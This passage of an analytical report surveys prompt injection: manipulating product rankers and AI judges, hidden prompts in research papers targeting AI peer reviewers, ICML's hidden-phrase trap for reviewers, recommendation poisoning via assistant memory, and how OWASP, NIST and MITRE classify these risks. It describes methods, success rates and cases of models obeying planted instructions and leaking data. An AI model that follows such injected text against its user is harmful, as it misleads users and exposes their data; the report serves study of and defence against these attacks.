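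The strongest method used one model to write additions to the description, tested them on the ranker and refined the most successful ones. It moved 24% of items to first place. On average, it raised items by 18% of the distance from last place to first, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. Rewriting the description to be more persuasive, without testing it on the ranker, moved 22% to first place. Strings of text that researchers had optimised using the ranker's internal weights promoted at most 10%.

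Many of the effective texts read like ordinary sales copy and claimed, for example, that a product was better than its competitors. A weaker method produced garbled text that ended in an instruction to the ranker, which is plainly an indirect injection. The problem of telling a false claim from a command therefore arises here too, except that a seller may legitimately praise a product. A filter that removed every persuasive description would remove most advertising. Nimase and colleagues used an AI judge to detect text meant to influence a ranking. When allowed to flag 6% of the original descriptions by mistake, it caught only 31% of the persuasive rewrites.

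The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. When the researchers scored texts from one earlier method with their own procedure, the average gain fell from 25% of the possible distance to 5%. The earlier procedure differed in prompt layout and wording, among other things. A seller's real advantage could depend as much on how a shopping assistant words its prompt.

### AI judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, often by asking which of two is better. Whoever writes an answer can add text addressed to the judge. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) found that simple injected text changed about 5% of verdicts to favour the attacker's answer. An attack that manipulated the judge's justification changed about 15–17%, and JudgeDeceiver, an existing method used for comparison, changed 23–24%.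 The paper also found that optimising the text against the judge's final decision was more effective than optimising it against the justification.

Other tests give far higher rates. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), a basic injection succeeded in 30–67% of cases, depending on the model, and an attack that repeatedly adapted its text succeeded in 43–74%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were considerably more resistant than the open models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites one study with success rates of 89–99% and another in which the choice of prompt template alone changed a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Reported rates range from 5% to 99%, which is too wide to support a general figure. The weakness affects research as well as products, because a developer who tunes a system to score well with an AI judge may be rewarding text that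 manipulates the judge.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Scientists have also tried to use prompt injection to influence reviews of their own work. In peer review, other researchers read a manuscript and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. Some reviewers give the manuscript to a chatbot and ask it to write the review, though this is often against the rules.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts. There were 17 such papers, mostly in computer science, according to a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. The authors had written the prompts in white or tiny text.

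*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes a search for phrases typical of hidden prompts on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts before or during peer review. The search found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten of the prompts asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three dictated most of the review, listing four strengths to praise, such as novelty and rigour, and telling the model to mention only minor, easily fixed weaknesses.

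Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers. He treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could add a prompt to the version they submit and remove it before posting the paper publicly. A phrase search would also miss prompts with unusual wording. The count shows that some authors tried this, but not how common it is.

### Whether the hidden text changes a review

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested prompt injection on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Ten models reviewed each paper with no injected text, with a line calling it good and asking for high scores, and with a line calling it bad and asking for low ones. For five of the models, the table gives the share of papers rated "borderline accept" or higher. Human reviewers gave such scores 43% of the time.

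| Model | No injected text | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because several models accepted nearly every paper even without the injection. The drop from 94% to zero is better evidence that one line can control the verdict, although an author has no reason to ask for a bad review. Llama and DeepSeek seem resistant, but this may be because they follow instructions poorly in general, since more than half of their reviews gave scores that do not exist on the conference's form.

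Keuper also checked whether hidden text reaches the model. ChatGPT's website read white and tiny text in a PDF, but Gemini's website did not, apparently because it processes an image of the page. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the injected line because Keuper had already converted the papers to plain text. A reviewer who uploaded the same PDF to Gemini's website might have received an unaffected review.

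Newer models differ widely in how much an injected instruction changes their reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from three conferences, using a doctored font that shows a person a copyright notice where the computer reads an instruction to write a positive review. Of the papers that it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the injection, Gemini 3 Flash raised 63–69% to 8 or more with it, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 raised less than 5% of the papers it had scored below 8, and Claude Haiku 4.5 less than 8%.

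These percentages apply only to papers whose scores had room to rise. Before the injection, Gemini 3 Flash had scored just 13% of ICLR 2025 papers below 8, so the injection raised only about one in twelve of all papers to 8 or above. This helps explain why *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found an average rise of only about 0.35 points across all 1,441 papers in its sample. *MMReview* (2025) found a typical rise of one or two points, and a smaller effect when the models received images as well as text.

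Li and colleagues also report that the injection softened the written criticism. Even GPT-5.4, whose scores hardly changed, made fewer negative remarks about roughly a third of the low-scoring papers. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since two reviews of the same paper can differ even without an injection.

The effect of hidden prompts also depends on what the reviewer asks for. When Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments, the hidden prompts did not change its output. All these experiments examined only the generated review. At a real conference, other reviewers and an editor would also influence the decision, so nobody knows whether a hidden prompt has ever got a paper accepted.

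### The authors' defence

One author withdrew his paper after Nikkei's enquiries, while another defended his prompt as protection against "lazy reviewers", according to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. His defence has some force, because the prompt affects only reviewers who hand the work to an AI, which many conferences and journals forbid.

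But a hidden request for praise doesn't show the author or the editor which reviewers used AI, because the favourable review it produces looks like any other. Lin points out that a genuine trap would use an instruction that doesn't help the author, such as one to review a different paper. An author could also have told the editor in advance which odd phrase to look for in the reviews. The prompts that Lin found all favoured their authors, and would put competing papers with no hidden text at a disadvantage.

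The defence also assumes that a reviewer who uses AI is breaking a rule. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. At a journal that allows limited use, the hidden text would manipulate a reviewer who had broken no rule.

Some authors may not have meant to cheat. Many of the prompts have identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. Lin therefore calls hiding such prompts a "questionable research practice", a milder charge than fraud. Li and colleagues report that the organisers of ICLR 2026 were stricter and classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

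### How ICML used hidden text to catch reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a working trap in 2026. Its organisers describe it in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The conference's rules allowed some reviewers to use a language model to understand papers and polish their reviews, while others had agreed not to use one at all. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, anyone who broke their assigned rules could have their own submissions rejected.

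For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. A person then checked every flagged review, partly to rule out cases where the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

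The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer designated for each paper had broken the rules. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. Their count is incomplete because the trap mainly catches people who paste a PDF into an AI tool and copy its answer, and because the trap was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

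ICML used the same technique as the authors who asked for praise. Both hid text in a document and relied on a chatbot to follow it against the wishes of the chatbot's user, so both count as prompt injection under the definition used here. But the organisers put their text in every submission, and it did not favour any paper or ask for a particular verdict. It also left a mark they could check, whereas the authors' text was useful only if nobody noticed it.

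The method still has drawbacks. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar approach that year. Sören Auer, one of its reviewers, found hidden text in a paper, assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. He argues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage the trust that peer review needs. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, however, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

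Shortly before the submission deadline, ICML's organisers tested leading models, and most of them obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Including a stock phrase in a review does not resemble an attack, and neither does asking a model to give slightly more weight to speed of response. GPT-5.4's resistance to a crude request for praise may therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat a request that looks harmless.

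### Recommendation poisoning through memory

If an AI assistant has a memory, a prompt injection can also bias its later conversations. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), a report by Microsoft security researchers, describes companies that try to exploit this by putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or in their emails. Clicking the button opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

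Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind (the report's introduction gives "over 50") from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, not criminals, and one was a security vendor. Free tools generate such buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

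The injected text comes from a company rather than the user, as in an indirect injection. Unusually, it arrives in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request.

An injection in a web page usually affects only the conversation in which the model reads the page, but memory can make the effect last. If the assistant saves the injected instruction as a note, the application can add that note to the context of later conversations, where it looks like one of the user's preferences. Weeks later, the user may ask for advice on software and receive a recommendation influenced by a button they have forgotten. Checking every source in that answer won't reveal the injected text, because it isn't in any of them.

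Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance director who commits millions to a supplier on poisoned advice. Its researchers counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anyone bought anything as a result. They write that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours others had reported in Copilot no longer occurred. Their sample came from email, so it would have missed website buttons whose links nobody had emailed.

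Many assistants let users inspect and delete the saved notes, which is easier than finding white text in a PDF. But users first have to suspect a problem, and a note naming a company as a trusted source looks much like one they might have requested.

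## How OWASP defines and ranks these risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten risks by priority, from LLM01 to LLM10. It has separate entries for prompt injection and for Misinformation, which covers output that misleads, but one incident can involve both. For example, a company that plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory has carried out a prompt injection, but the user experiences it as bad advice. The list is voluntary, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, according to Respan, which sells security tests for AI agents. The order can therefore influence which problems a company works on first.

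### Three editions of the list

OWASP published the first edition in 2023. The second, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024, and the third in August 2026. Respan compares the ranks:

| Risk (2026 name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
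| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (Overreliance in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (System Prompt Leakage in 2025) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Excessive Agency means a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Supply Chain covers models, data and software from other companies that turn out to be untrustworthy. Unbounded Consumption is uncontrolled use that brings a service down or increases its costs. Improper Output Handling occurs when an application passes the model's output to another program without checking it. The 2023 edition also ranked Insecure Plugin Design seventh and Model Theft tenth, but OWASP later moved their contents into other entries.

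OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list. The entry has grown, and the 2026 version covers instructions hidden in images and audio, as well as text that reaches the model through its memory or its own intermediate reasoning. Sensitive Information Disclosure climbed the most between the first two editions and has been second since November 2024.

OWASP listed Overreliance ninth in 2023 and renamed it Misinformation in the 2025 edition. Respan says this moved the focus from the user's behaviour to the model's output, but Invicti reads the 2025 text as still mostly about people who trust fluent answers too readily. The 2026 definition also includes output that looks credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a security flaw that doesn't exist and files an urgent ticket, which an engineer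 spends three hours investigating. The loss involves no attacker or careless user, since the engineer was right to investigate.

The same OWASP number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a test report that cites LLM06 without a year is ambiguous.

Accounts of the 2026 edition also differ slightly on the order of two risks and on the date. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, writes that misinformation and unbounded consumption rose "to the sixth and seventh spots", which could be read as their order. SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with OWASP, lists unbounded consumption before misinformation, as Respan and Invicti do. OWASP (2026) gives the date as 3 August on its download page, while Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. Eric (2026),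 in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese IT site, found 4 August on the cover and, a week later, a PDF whose publication date was still to be decided. On 12 August, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

### Causes and effects in one ranking

A diagram in the 2026 edition sorts the ten entries by the part they play in an attack. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a post on a French-language security site, describes it as three concentric rings:

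- The outer ring holds the entry points, which are Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning.
- The middle ring holds four amplifiers: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling.
- The centre holds the impacts, which are Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation.

Prompt injection is therefore a method of attack, while disclosure and misinformation are outcomes, so ranking it above them compares a cause with outcomes. The ranking may still help someone decide where to spend money, but it can't show that one problem is bigger than another, because prompt injection may cause some of the harm listed under disclosure.

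One event can fall under several entries. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, counts as Prompt Injection because the email contained instructions, and as Sensitive Information Disclosure because the attack exposed company data. It also counts as Improper Output Handling because it relied on the browser loading an image automatically. Invicti notes that the 2026 version of that entry explicitly covers programs that fetch outside resources named in a model's output.

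Another case shows how much the choice of category depends on the writer. DCOD describes an altered system instruction in Amazon Q's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The instruction could have led the assistant to run destructive commands on users' computers, but a syntax error prevented this. DCOD discusses the case under excessive agency, but it could equally go under prompt injection, because the instruction was meant to change the model's behaviour, or under supply chain, because it was inside a tool that users had installed.

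OWASP distinguishes some neighbouring entries from each other. According to Respan, Improper Output Handling covers unsafe use of output, Misinformation covers incorrect output, and Prompt Injection covers checks on what goes into the model. These distinctions separate the stages of an attack reasonably well, but an attack that passes through all the stages falls under all three entries.

The rings aren't strict either. Eric points out that the diagram gives the four amplifiers dashed outlines to show they can belong to more than one ring. Excessive Agency, for example, can be an entry point if the agent calls a tool that an attacker has already compromised. Some supply-chain attacks cause damage without any amplifier. Eric also concludes from the diagram that a company should first decide which of the impacts at the centre it can least tolerate, and only then choose which entries to work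 on.

### The model as component and as actor

The 2026 edition also limits its scope to models that work as components inside an application. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP's project leads describe a model that has become an actor as one "with tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions". The risks of such a model fall under the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list that OWASP published in December 2025. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the agentic list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and rogue agents.

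The CV-scoring model described earlier is a component because it only returns a verdict, while Grok was an actor when it used its own tools to leak a conversation. Copilot in the EchoLeak attack is harder to classify because it searched the victim's files but relied on the victim's browser to send anything out.

The list itself also does not fit the boundary well. Excessive Agency, now in third place, is about tools and permissions, which only matter once the model can act. The Prompt Injection entry covers attacks that persist in memory and attacks that trigger real actions. So the two lists overlap, and the boundary mostly indicates which document treats a problem in more depth. OWASP advises readers to use both.

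This overlap could affect how attacks are counted. An email that takes over an agent and makes it forward private files is a prompt injection on one list and a hijacked goal on the other. According to an unofficial summary by Claw Times, OWASP's round-up of exploits from the first months of 2026 filed each incident under two OWASP frameworks. That works for a round-up, but a ranking needs a rule for whether to count an incident in both categories or only one, and which one.

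### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Practitioners' votes alone decided the order in 2023 and 2025. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) could sort 6,639 of the records, and the rest lacked enough detail. OWASP gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. The project leads defended the low weight for incidents by arguing that one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement.

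They had good reason to be cautious, because "incident" covers very different things. A vulnerability database records flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry in one, although nobody is known to have lost data. A database of AI harms may record a chatbot's invented answer that involved no attacker and no flaw in the usual sense. Adding up these records gives a flaw found by researchers the same weight as a stolen customer database. The total gives some indication of how often each kind of problem is reported, but little of how much damage it does. ReversingLabs and Invicti also give no error rate for the classifiers.

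The vote and the incidents matched on some risks. Invicti says they match fully only on Sensitive Information Disclosure, but later in the same post says they match most clearly on Excessive Agency. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, also singles out Excessive Agency. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another security company, told ReversingLabs that the entry rose because agents with memory and access to files are now normal, whereas most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, doubts that it should rank so high. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave a company less safe.

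The votes and incident counts differed sharply for two other entries. Prompt Injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked by number of incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by number of incidents, which Respan describes as the widest disagreement on the list. OWASP must have sorted the incidents into more categories than the ten it published, because otherwise Prompt Injection couldn't have dropped out of the top ten.

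### Why a simple average doesn't give this order

The obvious way to combine the two sources is to average the ranks:

R = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × D

V is an entry's rank in the vote, D is its rank by number of incidents, and the entry with the lowest R comes first. The ranks in the next table are assumed rather than taken from OWASP's data, and were chosen to fit what OWASP's leads have described.

| Entry | Assumed V | Assumed D | R | OWASP's actual place |
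|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 7.0 | 7 |

On these assumptions, disclosure would come first, excessive agency second and prompt injection third. Prompt injection's score could be worse than 3.5, because the calculation places it eleventh by incidents, the best possible rank outside the top ten. The entry that came second in the vote would tie with prompt injection if it ranked eighth by incidents, and beat it if it ranked any higher. Since the vote and incidents roughly agreed about both disclosure and excessive agency, OWASP almost certainly didn't use a plain average of ranks.

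OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Suppose each entry gets scores from 0 to 100 for votes and for incidents. If prompt injection scored 100 for votes and 5 for incidents, its average would be 76.25. Disclosure, with 60 for votes and 95 for incidents, would average 68.75. Prompt injection would stay ahead as long as its lead in votes was more than a third of its deficit in incidents. Ranks don't show the size of a lead, so an entry that won the vote by a wide margin would do better if OWASP averaged scores.

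The project leads may also have adjusted the order themselves. Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the weights but not the formula, and their descriptions suggest different ranking methods. ReversingLabs writes that the 75/25 balance determines every final rank, but also that the incident data can move an entry "by a tier", which sounds more like a rule for adjusting an order that the vote had already set. Invicti says prompt injection keeps the top spot mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count.

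How much weight first place deserves depends on how OWASP set the ranking. If it averaged scores, prompt injection came first because it won the vote by a wide enough margin, and the explanation for its missing incidents did not affect the result. If the leads overrode the data because they found that explanation convincing, the case for first place depends on whether the explanation is right.

### Testing the "defense effect"

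OWASP's explanation, that security teams stop so many attacks that few reach public databases, is what it calls the "defense effect". Invicti and DCOD repeat it as a fact, but it depends on four claims:

1. Security teams put more effort into prompt injection than into most other risks.
2. Their effort stops many attacks that would otherwise succeed.
3. Attacks that fail rarely reach public databases.
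4. Without the defences, enough attacks would succeed to put prompt injection near the top.

The vote somewhat supports the claim about effort, since people who rank a risk first probably spend time on it. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on. But practitioners may worry about a risk without putting much time or money into it, so OWASP's explanation would be stronger with budgets or hours for each kind of risk.

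The evidence that defences stop attacks is mixed. Ye and colleagues found that models that resist familiar injections can still fail against a more elaborate one. Wilson says that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. SoftwareSeni, a software company, reports that Cisco found prompt-injection weaknesses in 73% of the working AI systems it audited. Cisco sells security products, and the systems it audits may not be typical, but the figure gives little reason to think that most companies have the problem under control.

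OWASP could reply that these findings concern the model, while good defences may be outside it. If an agent tries to obey a hidden instruction to email a file, but its account has no permission to send email, the attempt fails and nothing leaks. OWASP itself advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the rest of the system so that an attack does no serious damage. Saying that companies have done this is a much stronger claim than saying that they filter prompts, and the Cisco figure doesn't measure whether they have.

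Failed attacks stay out of public databases for every security problem, so their absence can't explain why prompt injection is so much rarer in the records than the others. Companies also work hard to prevent disclosure of sensitive information, yet it ranked high in the incident count as well as the vote. Two differences partly explain disclosure's higher count. Data can leak through a wrong permission or an employee's mistake, so a company that stops every attack will still have disclosures. Privacy law also requires companies to report many of them.

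Checking the last claim requires knowing how many attacks companies block. Businesses that filter prompts log what they block, and many serious attempts in those logs would support OWASP. Anyone counting them would first have to subtract false alarms, because a harmless message that mentions instructions may also trigger a filter.

The explanation also has a logical weakness, which is that no incident count could lower prompt injection's rank. Many recorded injections would be taken as evidence of a large risk, and few as evidence that teams are working hard against a large risk. OWASP needs another kind of evidence that could count against its view, and blocked attempts are the best candidate. If a company removed its defences and saw no more successful attacks than before, that would be stronger evidence, but few companies would agree to try this.

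### Three other explanations

Prompt injection may be rare in the records because victims don't notice or report it. Some injections, like the EchoLeak email, are designed to leave no sign. The housing association in the earlier example would have no reason to suspect the brochure, and a buyer influenced by a planted recommendation would probably never find out why the assistant made it.

Under-reporting and OWASP's explanation both imply that the count is too low. OWASP thinks most of the attacks fail, but if under-reporting is the main cause, many succeed and the defences are worse than they look. New reporting rules may not soon show which explanation is right. Europe's newest reporting deadlines took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, describes them as "aimed elsewhere".

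It's also possible that few people attempt serious attacks. A criminal who wants company data can send a phishing email or buy a stolen password, and both methods are familiar and cheap. The attackers in the Dragos study obtained private prompts by breaking into hosting companies, without fooling a model. If this explanation is right, the low count is accurate for now, but it could rise quickly once agents handle more money and attacks become more profitable. A practitioner could then still vote prompt injection first as a forecast, even though few incidents have been recorded so far.

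The remaining possibility is that the injections are in the database under other categories. Suppose 100 of the records describe injections. In 60 of them the attacker stole data, in 25 the model gave a false answer, and in 15 it only behaved strangely. A classifier that assigns one category per record based on the outcome would put 60 under disclosure, 25 under misinformation and 15 under prompt injection. A classifier that goes by the cause would put the same 100 records under prompt injection.

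OWASP's diagram offers a rough test of whether the classifiers sorted incidents by outcome. If they did, the impacts at the centre should have high counts and the entry points in the outer ring low ones. Consistent with this, two of the three impacts, disclosure and misinformation, rank high by incidents, and one entry point, prompt injection, is missing from the top ten. Excessive Agency isn't evidence either way, because an amplifier could gain or lose records under such a rule. The third impact, Unbounded Consumption, isn't either, because Help Net Security attributes its rise to the vote. Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning each fell one place, but only because Excessive Agency moved above them.

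The pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Disclosure and misinformation would have high counts even if every incident were sorted correctly, because both often happen without an attacker. A database of AI harms is bound to contain many false answers, since users can see them and journalists like to report them. Injections sorted into other categories could explain why prompt injection is missing, but misinformation would rank high without them.

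Security practitioners may also put misinformation near the bottom because they usually deal with attackers, and a model that makes up a fact on its own may look like a quality problem for another department. Invicti thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models a few years ago, when a wrong answer stayed in a chat window. Both reasons could be true. The high incident count shows that false output is common in the records, but the records do not include a comparison of the average harm from a false answer and from a successful injection.

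### Attacks on real systems

Independent evidence shows that people attempt injections outside the laboratory, but not how many attempts succeed. SoftwareSeni reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 injection techniques in real deployments in March 2026. That count is a better guide to the variety of attacks than to their volume, because a single attacker could use all 22 techniques and thousands of websites could share one. The live web is closer to the second case, since most of the instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found there came from a few templates.

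Descriptions of individual cases are unreliable too. SoftwareSeni writes that AI components in Grafana, a tool for monitoring computer systems, sent companies' data to an attacker-controlled server. Claw Times, drawing on OWASP's round-up, describes only a vulnerability, an injection that could let data out. Its weaker wording is probably deliberate, because it does say that attackers actively exploited a flaw in another product, Flowise. A count of incidents based on secondary accounts could therefore include a theft that never happened.

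SoftwareSeni's examples also include attackers who used Claude to help steal 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data from the Mexican government. As described, the attackers used the model as a tool and did not inject instructions into a system the government was running. If writers group the two together in articles about prompt injection, a classifier applied to those articles may do the same. Such errors would raise the injection count, so they can't explain its low rank, but they are another reason to distrust the exact figures.

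OWASP's round-up describes early 2026 as a "transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". OWASP thinks prompt injection has become a practical way to extract company data, and that attackers increasingly target agents' identities, the software that coordinates agents, and supply chains. Injections may also be undercounted as a result. For example, an attacker might use an injected instruction to take over an agent's credentials, and the incident report may describe the stolen credentials but mention the instruction only briefly, if at all.

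To find out how much of the gap comes from sorting, OWASP could give each of its 6,639 records two labels, one for how the problem began and one for what it led to. If prompt injection rose to near the top of the list of causes, the missing attacks were already in the data. If it stayed rare, companies' own records could help to choose between the other explanations. Many serious blocked attempts in the logs would support OWASP's view, while hardly any would suggest that attackers aren't trying. If attacks were under-reported, internal investigations would include successful injections that are missing from public databases.

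## How NIST, MITRE and other bodies classify the same harms

Other organisations publish labels that OWASP could use to record the cause and outcome of each incident. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal in one document and risks by the kind of harm in another. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps one catalogue of attackers' methods and another of software flaws.

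An invented case makes these schemes easier to compare. A bookkeeper at a small firm uses an AI assistant that can read her inbox, look up her contacts and send email. She receives a message that seems to come from a supplier, with a forged invoice for £4,800 attached and hidden instructions to the assistant in the message. When she asks the assistant to go through her email, it sends her contacts to a stranger and tells her that the invoice is genuine. The message has caused a theft of personal data and a false answer, and the firm also loses £4,800 if she pays.

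### Four objectives in NIST's taxonomy of attacks

In NIST's taxonomy, numbered AI 100-2e2025, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by four objectives:

- availability breakdown, in which the attacker stops other people from getting timely and consistent use of the system;
- integrity violation, in which the system produces output that serves the attacker;
- privacy compromise, in which the attacker obtains restricted information about the model or from the data it can access;
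- misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions, such as those against content that could harm others.

Misuse enablement is the only objective that NIST added for generative AI. The other three also appear in its scheme for predictive AI, which covers systems such as image classifiers.

The taxonomy separately classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. A direct injection requires only query access, which anyone who can type into the system has. An indirect injection requires resource control, meaning the ability to change something the model will read, such as a web page or document. An attacker with either kind of access may have different objectives, so NIST's index lists direct injection under all four and indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

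The chapter on indirect injection describes what attackers have done, mostly in demonstrations, under each of these three:

- Availability: injected text can make the model do a long task before it answers or tell it that it may not use its search function. It can also make the model replace letters with lookalikes, so that a later step in the application fails.
- Integrity: an injection can produce a false summary, hide a source, recommend a fraudulent product or send the user to a fake login page. It can also hijack an agent, which then does the attacker's task instead of the user's or as well as it.
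- Privacy: a model connected to an email account can forward messages to the attacker, and one that handles uploaded files can send their contents to an outside address. The model can also persuade users to reveal something and then leak it, which NIST calls "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks".

This chapter's list of objectives omits misuse, perhaps because people who want forbidden content usually ask for it themselves. NIST covers planted jailbreaks by listing jailbreaking as a technique for integrity attacks, so it classifies a jailbreak according to whether the attacker typed it or planted it.

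Direct injections can also compromise privacy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed requests extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. In other research, some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though a model may attribute an address to the wrong person.

The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, not failures that arise without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It would not cover an assistant that approved the invoice through its own error.

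NIST's catalogue page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists no edition later than March 2025. NIST uploaded a corrected PDF on 1 April 2025, with updated author affiliations and better figure descriptions. On 3 June it announced that it had found an error on page x, which holds part of the index of attacks, and might correct it in a later revision. The index also omits two codes used in the chapter on indirect injection, NISTAML.016 for availability attacks and NISTAML.017 for time-consuming tasks, so a count of attacks based on the index would miss both.

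### Twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile

Organisations that use generative AI are the main audience for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document numbered AI 600-1 and usually called the Generative AI Profile. It lists twelve risks, and some of them, such as environmental impact, need no attacker. Five are relevant to the harms of prompt injection:

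- Data privacy covers the leakage, unauthorised use or disclosure of personal and other sensitive data.
- Information security covers attacks on AI systems, and also the help that AI systems may give to people attacking something else.
- Information integrity concerns content that fails to separate fact from opinion or fiction, or that could feed large disinformation campaigns.
- Confabulation is NIST's name for hallucination.
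- Harmful bias and homogenisation covers discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform.

NIST classifies prompt injection, direct and indirect, under information security. The consequences it mentions there are theft of proprietary data and malicious code running on someone's machine. A risk manager who reads only about information integrity or confabulation could therefore miss that an outsider can deliberately cause a false answer.

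Induced bias fits even less well, because NIST wrote the harmful-bias category for discrimination and similar problems. An organisation that used that category to look for recommendations skewed by prompt injection would probably test for the wrong thing.

NIST appears not to have changed AI 600-1 since publishing it in July 2024, but its categories may change. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework that AI 600-1 belongs to. Such a revision would be most likely to affect the information integrity and harmful bias categories. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is organised around what defenders do, such as detecting an attack and recovering from it, so it doesn't offer another list of harms.

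### Techniques and tactics in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attacks step by step, which neither of the NIST documents does. It does this by separating tactics from techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS borrows this design from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking. The July 2026 version of ATLAS has 16 tactics.

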